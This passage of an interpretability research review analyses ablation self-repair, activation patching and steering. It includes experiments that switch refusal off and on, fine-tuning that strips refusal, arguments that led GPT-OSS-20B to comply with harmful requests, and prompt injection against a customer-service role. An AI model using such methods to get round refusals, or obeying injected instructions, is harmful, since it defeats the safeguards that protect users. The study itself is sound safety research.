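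Anti-erasure and copy suppression both involve opposition that was present before the ablation. Gupta and colleagues, who were studying why compressing a model damages some abilities, measured how much of the total repair comes from this opposition weakening. In the task with the two names, they ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the repair into three parts that add up to the total: weaker copy suppression, changes in the other heads and MLPs, and final normalization.

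Ablating the ten most important heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression by the copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalization for the remaining 0.14 or so. Those heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits before the ablation, so weaker suppression could add little more. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much repair as weaker suppression did.

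The balance also depended on model size. The table compares the smallest and largest of the six Pythia models tested, after ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression before ablation | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Change in margin after removing 0.5 logits | +0.05 | −0.38 |

After the ablation, the small model was slightly more confident than before, while the large model's confidence fell by most of the amount the ablation removed. Backup responses still limited the drop in the large model. In a separate test with a larger ablation, holding the responding heads at their normal outputs increased the drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Results from small models may therefore overstate how strongly larger models counteract an override, although the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70%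 of the removed effect on a different task and after whole-layer ablations.

A head that adds support after a deletion did not necessarily switch on because of it. Its contribution may always shrink as the signal from the earlier heads strengthens and grow as that signal weakens. These results therefore don't establish that only a third of the repair in GPT-2 XL was opposition the model already had, with the rest coming from components reacting to the damage. An experimenter has to vary the signal in steps to tell whether a head switches on after damage or always responds this way.

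### Ablation as one point on a scale

Ahmad and colleagues did this, using the dose scale from the toy calculation. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. They used only pairs that the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, called the core, that account for slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict.

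Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With $m$ as the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, they set the activation to

$$a(d) = m - \frac{d}{2}\Delta.$$

As before, 1 is the normal state, 0 is neutral and −1 is the partner's value. The tested values were 1, ½, 0, −½, −1, −3, −5 and −7.

An ordinary ablation that sets the neuron to $v$ also has a dose on this scale, $d = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Setting the neuron to zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Setting it to its average over a balanced dataset is neutral on average, but the dose can be large for a pair with a small difference, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in their data. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on which prompt is drawn. These uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise in earlier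 ablation studies. This would be hard to check for Rushing and Nanda's results, since ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how each later neuron or attention direction $r$ responds, using a nested intervention:

1. They ran the model on a statement with the core held at dose $d$ and recorded the margin for the correct verdict.
2. They ran it on the partner statement, with the core held at the mirror-image value on the other side of the midpoint, and saved the activation of $r$.
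3. They repeated the first run with the saved activation in place of $r$'s own.

The contribution of $r$, written $E_r(d)$, is how much the margin falls between the first run and the third. A positive value means $r$ supports the correct verdict at that dose, and a negative value means it opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so its own effect on the margin cancels. Unlike a direct effect, $E_r$ also includes the effect $r$ has through the layers above it.

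Between 1 and −1, the contributions followed an approximately straight line,

$$E_r(d) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r d.$$

The first term is $r$'s contribution from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$ gives the dependence on the core. If the slope is negative, $r$ is a counterweight that opposes the core's signal, and if it is positive, $r$ is a relay that passes the signal on. A counterweight can still support the correct verdict overall if its first term is large enough.

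One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B normally acts as a counterweight to the model's verdict, contributing −2.9 on true statements. As the intervention gets stronger, this opposition shrinks, reverses and then levels off. The neuron's contribution was −0.5 at a dose of −1, +2.9 at −3, +4.0 at −5 and +4.1 at −7. Someone who tested only strong doses would miss the initial opposition and conclude that the neuron had responded by supporting the original verdict.

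Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The data were not precise enough to determine the slopes of the other 13. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical of language models, because Ahmad and colleagues only considered directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at two held-back doses, ½ and −½. The $R^2$ ranged from 0.65 for Mistral to 0.91 for Llama. This is good evidence for a gradual response and against a switch that stays off until the signal disappears. It is weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because the held-back doses lie between the fitted ones and a quadratic curve predicted the contributions more accurately, though it barely changed the slopes.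 The results also don't rule out a component that does nothing in the normal state and activates only after an ablation.

The law also held on the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already labeled the heads. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed it, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times that of the next head. Five of the seven were backup name movers, so at least in this model, the extra support from backup heads is also a gradual response to the name movers' signal. The same could be true of the 0.51 logits that Gupta and colleagues attribute to other components in GPT-2 XL, but they did not vary the dose.

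Another head, the second negative name mover, at first seemed to break the rule because its response was curved. It depends on the core largely through the copy-suppression head. When Ahmad and colleagues held both the core and the copy-suppression head fixed, its response became nearly linear.

### Why one study finds 30% and another at most 4.5%

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalization could explain the changes they saw. For the strongest counterweight in each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half of the cases it predicted a change in the wrong direction. This seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two experiments do different things to the residual stream. If the intervention adds $\delta w$ to a stream $h$, the squared length becomes

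$$\lVert h + \delta w\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\delta\langle h, w\rangle + \delta^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Removing a component that points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the middle term negative, and the stream usually gets shorter. The last term grows with the square of the change, so reversing the component and pushing it further eventually makes the stream longer. At a dose of −7 in Qwen, the stream was about 12% longer on true statements, which reduces all logits, whereas a shorter stream would increase them.

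The percentages also measure different things. Rushing and Nanda divide the effect of rescaling by the direct effect of the head they removed, whereas Ahmad and colleagues divide it by the change in a single later neuron's contribution. The Qwen neuron also switched from opposition to support, which rescaling by a positive factor could not cause. Ahmad and colleagues still recommend controlling for rescaling in deletions.

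### Resistance to overriding and to amplifying

The dose experiments also show how the verdict changes as an override gets stronger. The table gives the margin for the correct verdict, summed over the true and false versions of each statement and averaged over pairs. A negative value means the intervention has reversed the verdict on balance.

| Model | Normal (1) | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
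| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 3.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 | −12.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −5.6 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 8.5 | −4.7 | −15.8 | −23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.6 | 5.0 | −3.9 | −10.5 | −15.9 |

Giving the core its partner's value never reversed the verdict, so ordinary activation patching at these neurons would fail as an override. Compensation only partly explains this. Linear interpolation between the first two columns gives Qwen a margin of about 13.6 with the core neutral, which must come through other routes. An experimenter could overcome this margin with a larger dose, as the table shows, or perhaps by editing more components. The failure doesn't imply that the edit should have come earlier.

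Resistance also did not increase as the override began to succeed. The steps from 1 to −1 and from −1 to −3 change the dose by the same amount, but the second lowered the margin more in all four models. Later steps had less effect in three of them, after the verdict had already flipped.

In the range where the law holds, then, the later layers' opposition is always present and isn't a special reaction to an override. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this opposition raises the dose an override needs but doesn't make any particular layer a better place to intervene. The experiment can't directly test whether the choice of layer matters, because Ahmad and colleagues always intervened on the same core neurons. It also covers only two tasks, giving a one-word verdict and choosing between two names. A refusal or a personality trait, which can develop over many tokens, may behave differently.

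The larger gap is that they tested no dose above the normal one, so they never amplified anything. If the line for the Qwen neuron continued to higher doses, its contribution would go from −2.9 in the normal state to about −5.3 at a dose of 3, and the neuron would oppose amplification as well. But the responses level off beyond −1 and may also level off above 1. The normal state is already at the upper end of the range in which the law holds, so an amplifying edit leaves that range immediately, while an override can change the dose by two units first. If opposition stops growing soon after the dose passes 1, amplifying would be easier than overriding for the same change in dose, even if the best site were the same for both.

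Rushing and Nanda tested what happens when a signal is raised above its normal level. They took a late attention head in GPT-2 Medium and added its output back into its own input at one, three and five times the normal strength. The head's direct effect fell in proportion to how much they added. Other heads strengthened their own signal instead, so this damping isn't universal.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied whole layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tends to point partly against the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They then scaled one layer's contribution and measured the next layer's response. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly as the scale rose from zero to twice the normal size, and began to weaken beyond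 that. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction that the missing one would have.

This is the best evidence here that damping works in both directions, but it is indirect because cosine similarity measures only the angle between two contributions, not their size or their effect on the output. The pattern is also missing from GPT-2, where copy suppression is strong, so it can't be the same mechanism as the counterweights on that task.

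The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to measure how that layer responds to the main directions in the previous layer's output. Where correction was present, the responses formed two clusters, with some directions canceled almost completely and others strengthened by about half. They suggest steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, but they haven't tried it. If that works, changing the direction of an edit could make an override succeed without moving it to another layer.

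## Switching refusal off and on by copying activations

Ablation shows how much a behavior depends on a component, but it can leave the network in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Activation patching instead copies activations from a run where the model behaved the other way. The experimenter can then copy in the opposite direction and check whether the same layer and positions are enough for both changes. Refusal suits this test because a model will often answer one prompt and refuse another that is almost identical.

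### Matched runs that answer and refuse

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, two versions of each two-option question. In one version, the instruction is to answer with exactly A or B, and in the other it is to withhold the answer for safety reasons and write "REFUSE". The prompts otherwise match and have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The questions are harmless. Liu and colleagues accepted this artificial refusal because real harmful requests don't come with a matched version that the model answers in the same format.

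They call the two kinds of patch answer release and refusal restoration. Release copies activations from the answering run into the refusing run, to test whether the model gives the answer it withheld. Restoration copies them in the other direction, to test whether the model starts refusing. Each patch replaces the entire residual stream at one layer, at one or more positions counted back from the end of the prompt. The last three positions hold only formatting that the chat template adds: a marker that opens a turn, the word "assistant" and a line break.

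A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, recovered the correct answer perfectly from the refusing runs, so the model still represents the answer when it refuses. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a patch with two tests. The first, the answer channel, compares only the logits of "A" and "B" at the end of the prompt and records how often the correct letter has the higher one. The second scores the generated text, which counts as an answer if it begins with the correct letter and as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "refuse", "cannot" or "sorry". One output can count as both.

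### What the score of 0.50 means

When Liu and colleagues copied activations at only the last position, releasing the answer gave the correct letter the higher logit in every case, at every layer from 16 to 26. Restoring the suppression scored 0.50 across the same layers. They call this difference a locality gap and conclude that a local edit is enough to release an answer but not to suppress it again.

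But 0.50 is also what the refusing run scores without any patch. The model is about to write "REFUSE" and has little reason to favor either letter, so the correct one wins about half the time. The answering run starts at 1.00, and restoration brings it down to the refusing run's own level. On this measure, both patches give the receiving run the score of the run they copied from. A perfectly symmetric switch would produce the same gap of 0.50, so the gap is not evidence of an asymmetry. (In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusing run scores 0.66 and restoration 0.00, which doesn't fit this explanation either, so the generated text is a safer guide.)

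Release and restoration do affect the generated text differently. After release at layer 22 or 26, every output begins with the correct letter. Restoration at layers 16, 22 and 26 lowers the share of correct answers from 1.00 to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.00 respectively, but the refusal rate is 0.00 at all three layers.

The scoring still favors release because a single letter counts as an answer. Release is often incomplete, as half of the outputs that begin with the correct letter also contain a refusal phrase.

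### Why copying a late state works trivially

The logits for the next token depend only on the last position's final residual stream. If an experimenter replaces that state with the one from another run, the logits become those of the other run, because the patch copies a decision that has already been made. Patching one or two layers earlier will usually give a similar result, since little of the network remains to change it. Success at this depth therefore doesn't show that the model makes the decision there, or that a smaller edit at the same place would work.

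This guarantee covers only one token. To produce the next one, the model processes a new position, and attention at each layer retrieves information stored for earlier positions. A patch at one layer changes the stored information only in the layers above it, and only at the patched positions. Qwen2.5-7B has about a dozen layers above layer 16 but only one or two above layer 26. After a restoration at layer 26, almost everything later tokens can retrieve from the prompt still comes from the answering run, including the instruction to answer with A or B.

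Patching the end of the network can therefore be enough to change one token, but changing a whole sentence may require an earlier or wider patch. This follows from the architecture and would explain why restoring activations late in the network stops the answer without producing a refusal.

But the number of tokens can't be the full explanation. Liu and colleagues also had the model write full sentences, beginning with the right letter in one run and the wrong letter in the other. A late patch at a single position switched the leading letter every time in both directions. The rest of the required sentence followed in 100% of cases when the patch installed the wrong answer, but in only 17% when it restored the right one.

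### Wider patches

Liu and colleagues then copied activations at more positions. The table shows the share of outputs that count as answers and as refusals. All restoration results are for layer 16, and the release results are for the layers they report.

| Positions copied | Release: answers / refusals | Restoration: answers / refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 1.00 / 0.50 (layers 22 and 26) | 0.50 / 0.00 |
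| Last two | 0.50 / 0.00 (layer 16) | 0.17 / 0.66 |
| Last three | 1.00 / 0.00 (layers 16 and 22) | 0.00 / 0.84 |

Patching three positions at layer 16 restores refusal in most cases, making restoration nearly as effective as release. Release also needed three positions to produce the right answer every time with no leftover refusal. The asymmetry therefore appears mostly when a patch covers few positions or is applied at a late layer.

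Both the number of positions and the layer matter. Copying activations at three positions produced refusals in only 17% of cases when done at layer 22 instead of layer 16, which supports the idea that some overrides have to come early. But copying one position at layer 16 produced no refusals at all, which supports the rival idea that they need more positions. More positions don't always help. When Liu and colleagues added a fourth at layer 16, restoring refusal failed, and the model answered every question correctly. They don't know why. The fourth position lies just outside the formatting that opens the model's turn, and they did not test it without the other three.

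They repeated the experiment on free-form requests for speeches, social media threads and blog posts with harmful content. They kept the 66 of 108 candidate pairs in which the model reliably answered one version and refused the other. A larger set of 283 pairs consists mostly of speeches. Here, a release is successful if the model writes the harmful content rather than refusing or giving a safe analysis of the topic.

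| Layer | Release, 66 pairs | Restoration, 66 pairs | Release, 283 pairs | Restoration, 283 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

These results are better evidence of a difference in depth than those from the two-option questions, because here a released answer is also a long text. Release works about equally well at all three layers, but restoration works only at layer 16, the earliest of them. Perhaps a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, while one that has begun to refuse a request it would normally answer goes back to answering. Liu and colleagues excluded requests for emails and articles because the model did not refuse them consistently, and this selection limits how far the result generalizes.

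### Two overrides of different behaviors

A strong instruction of any kind might produce the same pattern, so Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction to refuse with an instruction to give the wrong letter. Single-position patches then worked in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, they restored either letter in every case. In Llama-3.1-8B, the generated text contained the right letter in 83% of cases and the wrong one in 100%.

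Liu and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is specific to refusal, but this control also removes two other differences. Both outputs are now single letters, and the answer channel can register complete success in both directions. They also tried instructions to write "C", "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP". Release worked every time, but they report no results for the reverse patch. If the reverse patch failed to make the model write "PASS", the difficulty would come from leaving the two-letter format and have little to do with refusal.

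Release and restoration require the patch to produce different behaviors, but both are overrides, so the experiments don't compare amplifying with overriding. To test amplification, an experimenter could copy a state from a run with a stronger preference for refusing into a run that already refuses, and measure the change in margin.

The results rule out a simple form of the hypothesis, that overriding always requires an early site, because release is an override and works late in the network. In the free-form tests, how late an override could work depended on which behavior it had to install.

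This pattern varies by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and two Gemma 4 models, single-position release produced an answer every time, while restoration produced refusals in at most 17% of cases. In Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, single-position patches produced neither answers nor refusals in the generated text. Relying on the probe and the answer channel would have led the experimenters to greatly overestimate their control over these larger models.

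### When the model has already decided

An edit that changes only the evidence for a decision stops working after the layer where the model has computed that decision, whereas a whole-state patch still works. This layer is the commitment depth, and comparing two interventions can give different results before and after it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied this with pairs of similar requests, such as how to embezzle an employer's funds and how to handle them honestly. Copying activations from the harmful request into the harmless one adds harmful content, and copying them the other way removes it from the harmful request. Refusal is measured internally, by how far the model's state just before the reply lies along a refusal direction.

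At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, adding harmful content to 36 requests raised this measure by 0.142 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.086 to 0.212. Removing harmful content lowered it by only 0.014, and the interval included zero. If $e$ is the effect of adding harmful content and $d$ the effect of removing it, the reported asymmetry scores match the formula

$$A = \frac{|e| - |d|}{|e| + |d|}.$$

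The score $A$ is 1 if only adding has an effect and −1 if only removing does. Here it is +0.82. New evidence seems able to turn Llama's refusal on but not off.

Removing harmful content worked at earlier layers, however. It lowered the measure by 0.12 at layer 8, 0.11 at layer 12 and 0.20 at layer 14, but the effect disappeared at layer 16. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the comparison at layer 12, the score changed from +0.82 to −0.28, so removal now had the larger effect. On this account, refusal was already determined by layer 16, and the original test intervened too late to reverse it.

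OLMo-3-7B commits at a later layer. Removing harmful content still had a clear effect at layer 16, where the asymmetry score was −0.20, compared with −0.54 at layer 12. The gap between the two models shrank from about 1.03 at layer 16 to 0.26 at layer 12, before either had committed. Comparing them only at layer 16 would have suggested a difference in kind, when most of the gap came from one model committing earlier than the other.

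Both swaps had an effect in Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which single-position restoration never produced a refusal. Adding harmful content moved the internal measure 0.68 towards refusal, and removing harmful content moved it 2.70 away. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, because a shift along a refusal direction need not lead to a written refusal. It also agrees with their finding that this model is easier to move away from refusal than towards it.

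The Llama result is good evidence against a latch but weak evidence for anything more precise. The interval for the score at layer 12 runs from −0.47 to +0.03, so it is not clear that removing harmful content has the larger effect. The effect of removing it at that layer was −0.11 in one run and −0.57 in another, a fivefold difference. Reblitz-Richardson also had some freedom in choosing layer 12, because the effect was reliable across a range of layers.

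A single commitment depth doesn't fit perfectly either, because adding harmful content at layer 16 still had an effect, which it shouldn't have if Llama had fully decided by then. The model may settle on refusing a harmful request earlier than it settles on answering a harmless one. Both swaps are again overrides, since each pushes against what the model would otherwise do. In Llama, overriding a refusal by changing the evidence has to happen at an earlier layer than overriding an answer. In the free-form tests on Qwen, however, installing a refusal had to happen earlier than removing one. The two experiments differ in the model, the kind of edit and the outcome measured, so neither order is a general rule.

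### When one side has more room to move

Even before the model commits, a comparison can be unfair because one behavior starts closer to the point where it flips. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, a companion paper by Reblitz-Richardson, describes such a case in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. That experiment inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning rather than patching activations, but the problem is the same.

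The model refused all 7 harmless requests when given an argument that the request was harmful, but it complied with none of the 7 harmful requests when given an argument that the request was acceptable. The asymmetry score was 1.0, with a confidence interval of zero width. That interval comes from resampling the results, and resampling seven failures can only produce more failures, so the zero width doesn't show that the estimate is precise. With 0 successes in 7 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 43%.

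The model could still move towards refusing the harmless requests, but it already refused the harmful ones very firmly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin for refusing is −1 on each harmless request and +6 on each harmful one, and that one argument raises the margin on harmless requests by 3 while the other lowers it on harmful requests by 3. The model's decision would then flip on 7 of 7 harmless requests, which end at +2, and on 0 of 7 harmful ones, which end at +3, even though both arguments are equally strong.

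The usual remedy is to test borderline requests, which the model refuses about half the time. GPT-OSS-20B has very few of these, because it changes abruptly from answering to refusing as requests become more harmful. Reblitz-Richardson instead used increasingly strong arguments. The strongest argument made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 of the same 10 in a replication. So the model's refusals are reversible, and the apparent failure came from the test.

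With so few requests, 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 83%. This shows that reversal is possible, but not whether it is as easy as inducing a refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how far the activations moved along the refusal direction, which could have revealed shifts too small to flip the answer. They moved towards compliance as the arguments got stronger, but they moved as far along about one in five random directions, so this measurement adds no support.

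Limited headroom is an even bigger problem when comparing amplification with overriding, because a behavior the model already tends to produce often scores near the maximum before any intervention. Experimenters can avoid this problem by measuring margins or by using prompts on which the model is about equally likely to produce the behavior or not.

### Depth profiles from other patching experiments

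Three other studies copied activations at many layers. Their profiles look different partly because they copied different positions.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six models on harmful examples. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the models refused at most 6% of harmful requests. The researchers then ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same tokens and copied the original's full state into the fine-tuned version at one layer. They copied it at every prompt position and at every generation step.

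Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved up through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches up to layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of requests. A patch at layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, and patches at later layers restored it slightly more often. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first measured layer where refusal reaches half its maximum. The average transition depth ranged from 47% of the way through the network in one model to 81% in another.

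Restoring refusal at the last layer cannot fail in this setup, because the experimenters renew the patch for every token, so the patched model writes exactly what the original would have written. Late restoration failed in Qwen2.5-7B when the experimenters patched only the prompt, so that failure can't mean that late layers are always unsuitable for producing a refusal.

For three models, Lee and colleagues also copied states the other way, from a fine-tuned version into the original, to remove refusal. They had frozen the lower layers of these fine-tuned versions during training. In Tulu-3-8B, restoration reached half its maximum at layer 17, and removal at that layer cut refusal from 100% to between 28% and 47%. In OLMo-2-7B, restoration crossed the halfway point at layer 18 and removal at layer 19. Restoration and removal therefore worked from about the same depth in both models.

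This symmetry is unsurprising because the two versions of each model differ only in the layers that fine-tuning changed. Copying a state in either direction has an effect once that state has passed through enough of those layers. The transition marks where two particular runs diverge rather than a fixed location for refusal, so it moves when fine-tuning changes different layers. When Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama, fine-tuning still removed refusal, but the transition shifted from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28.

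Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, used prompts that differ much less. The 64-layer Qwen model they tested sometimes refuses a harmful statement but accepts the same claim written as a question and followed by "Yes". In 13 such cases, they copied the activations at the last two positions from the refused prompt into the accepted one and measured how much of the difference in first-token logits disappeared. Through layer 24, at most 3% disappeared. The share rose to 40% at layer 37 and 60% at layer 48, and stayed at 87% to 89% from layer 51 to layer 60. It reached 100% at the last layer, but Xu and colleagues call this trivial because the state there directly sets the logits.

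They also tested removing and restoring actual refusals late in the network, and both worked when they patched many positions. At layer 52, copying states from a plain question into the refused statement removed refusal in 4 of 7 cases when they copied only the final position, and in all 7 when they copied the 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt. Copying 21 positions at the same layer from the refused statement into the affirmed question restored refusal in 12 of 13 cases.

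Copying activations at a single position therefore doesn't always remove a refusal, and copying them about four fifths of the way through a network can restore one. The samples are small, and Xu and colleagues chose cases where a slight change in wording had already changed the outcome, so these overrides may have needed only a small change to the activations.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, studied prompt injection, in which text in the input tells a model to ignore its assigned role. They gave Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the role of a customer service assistant. In runs where the model obeyed an injected instruction, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the average state from runs where it had resisted. Replacing the state at layers up to 18 had little effect, but replacing it at layer 24 made the model resist in about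 92% of cases. In other models, the effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the network.

A probe could detect the attack from the first layer, so the late peak does not mean that information about the attack first appears in late layers. An early patch at the last token probably fails because attention in later layers brings the same information back from the rest of the prompt. If so, the profile shows when that information has reached the last token, which may be well after the model first uses it elsewhere.

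Layer 24 also does not appear to compute whether the model refuses. Copying only its attention output or only its MLP output changed the result in 21% of cases, while copying the full state changed it in 90%. Most of the relevant information was already in the residual stream before layer 24. Liu and colleagues found similar results in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the attention output, the MLP output or any of 84 individual heads had no effect in either direction.

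| Study | Override | Positions copied | Depth at which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, free-form requests | Refusing to answering | Prompt only | 57% to 93%, all tested layers |
| Liu and colleagues, free-form requests | Answering to refusing | Prompt only | 57%, but not 79% or later |
| Lee and colleagues | Answering to refusing | Every position and generation step | From 47% to 81% onwards, depending on the model |
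| Xu and colleagues | Answering to refusing, first token only | Last two in the prompt | From about 80% onwards |
| Wen and colleagues | Obeying an injection to resisting it | Last in the prompt | From about 67% onwards |

High success rates in the last layers can also come from general disruption. Wen and colleagues compared their patch with a random change of the same size on two public sets of attacks. On one set, the patch changed the outcome in 70% of cases at layer 24, and the random change did so in 13%. At layer 36, both changed it in 61%. Without this control, the last layer would look almost as good a site as layer 24.

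The choice of donor matters as much as the layer. For attacks embedded in retrieved documents, an average from similar attacks changed the outcome in 16% of cases at layer 24, while an average from direct attacks changed it in 95% of the same cases at that layer. The retrieved documents covered many topics, which probably blurred the first average. An experimenter who tried only the first donor might have concluded that the override needed a different layer. The method also worked much worse outside simple chat. When the model reasoned before replying, the peak rate fell to 21%, and in tests where models used tools, the patches did no better than random changes.

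One of Wen and colleagues' tests nearly solves the headroom problem. They selected prompts on which Qwen3-4B sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, resisting 57% of the time on average. At layer 24, copying in the average resisting state raised the resistance rate to 93%, but copying in the average obeying state left it at 54%. The rate could have fallen further, since a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. Copying at a single late position was enough to move the model towards declining an instruction but not towards following one, the reverse of what restoration and release showed in Qwen2.5-7B.

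That difference could still come from how far each replacement moved the model's state. Replacing a state changes it by its distance from the donor state, and the states on these undecided prompts may already have been close to the average obeying state. Copying in that average would then have changed very little. To tell whether the model is harder to move towards obeying than towards refusing, an experimenter would have to measure the distance in each direction and make the two equal.

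## Whether a steering push survives the later layers

The residual stream carries a steering vector towards the output, so the vector can fade only if later layers write in the opposite direction. Researchers can check for this by injecting a vector at one layer and measuring how much of it remains at later layers.

### Fading along the original direction

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) is a study of whether models can notice such injections. It compares runs with and without an injected vector $v$ and measures how much of the difference still lies along $v$ at each later layer $l$:

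$$\mathrm{proj}^{(l)} = \frac{\big(r^{(l)}_{\text{inject}} - r^{(l)}_{\text{baseline}}\big)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), this projection decays exponentially over the following layers, and the cosine similarity between the two streams rises back towards 1. The falling projection is better evidence than the rising cosine that later layers cancel the vector. The cosine could rise even if the vector were untouched, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it and the vector then makes up a smaller share of it.

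The paper gives two explanations for why injections at layer 20 fail to influence the output. The more plausible one is that too few layers remain to process the injection. The other is this decay, but a late injection passes through fewer layers than an early one, so less of it should have faded by the end.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow and colleagues found that a probe's direction faded unless they added it at several layers, and that this fading determined whether behavior changed. They had Llama-3.1-8B rate how happy or sad short stories were from 0 to 10. Adding the probe's happiness direction at layer 8 alone didn't change the ratings, but adding probe directions at every layer from 7 to 14 did. The difference-of-means vector changed the ratings when added at just one layer.

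Whether a push fades therefore seems to depend on its direction as well as the site. A probe's direction is good for detecting a concept, but later layers may not use it. A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between two sets of real activations, so it may be closer to a change the model makes on its own. The size of the push could also matter, because the probe vectors had length one before scaling while the difference-of-means vectors kept their natural length, and steering eight layers applies more total push than steering one. A push several times as large at a single layer would show whether the repetition was necessary.

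In *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), the size of a push clearly affected how well it survived the later layers. The paper studies diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a noisy draft over many steps. Probes can estimate from the models' activations how far along this process is. When a push at layer 6 changed this estimate, the later layers brought it almost back to normal, but pushes towards extreme values left a difference from normal that lasted into the deepest layers.

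*From Edges to Depth* tested distance swaps at different sites in a vision transformer. The table compares the sites by how much of the initial effect a separate probe at each later layer could still detect, averaged over 20 pairs of images.

| Layer of the swap | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12, the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 6% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% |
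| 11 | 48% | – | 48% |

An earlier swap is therefore not always better. The swap at layer 8 kept the largest share of its effect through the next layer, but the swap at layer 11 had the largest effect at the end because it had only one layer to pass through. Averaged over all the layers up to the last, the swaps at layers 1, 5 and 8 each kept about 63% to 66% of their effect per layer. The layer 1 swap ended up weakest mainly because more layers followed it. These figures measure only what a probe can read, and the study did not test whether the swaps changed how the model classified the images.

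### Fading or changing direction

Later layers can re-encode the information in a steering vector along a different direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions for the same property at different layers of four models. Directions two layers apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, while those eight layers apart were about as similar as random vectors. The direction for a risk-taking persona was an exception, with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers. Projecting onto the original vector can therefore exaggerate how much a steering push fades. Training a new probe at each layer, as Bigelow and colleagues and the vision study did, reduces this problem.

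Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, followed pushes that did change behavior. They used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector that improves mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. Vectors at many different layers worked about equally well. An early vector might therefore simply turn into the vector that training finds at a later layer. To test this, they measured the shift that steering at layer $i$ causes in the state $F$ reaching layer $\ell$,

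$$\Delta F_{<\ell,i}(x) = F_{<\ell}(x; s_i) - F_{<\ell}(x),$$

where $s_i$ is the vector added at layer $i$.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shifts for individual tokens spread out as they moved through the network. Their cosine similarity with the average shift was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, then fell but stayed above 0.3. The shifts also became nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained at the later layers, so an early vector does not become a copy of a later one. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither worked as well, although orthogonal vectors can produce the same behavior.

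The shifts became more alike again near the output. By the final layer, the average shifts from steering at any two earlier layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The shift from the last layer's vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

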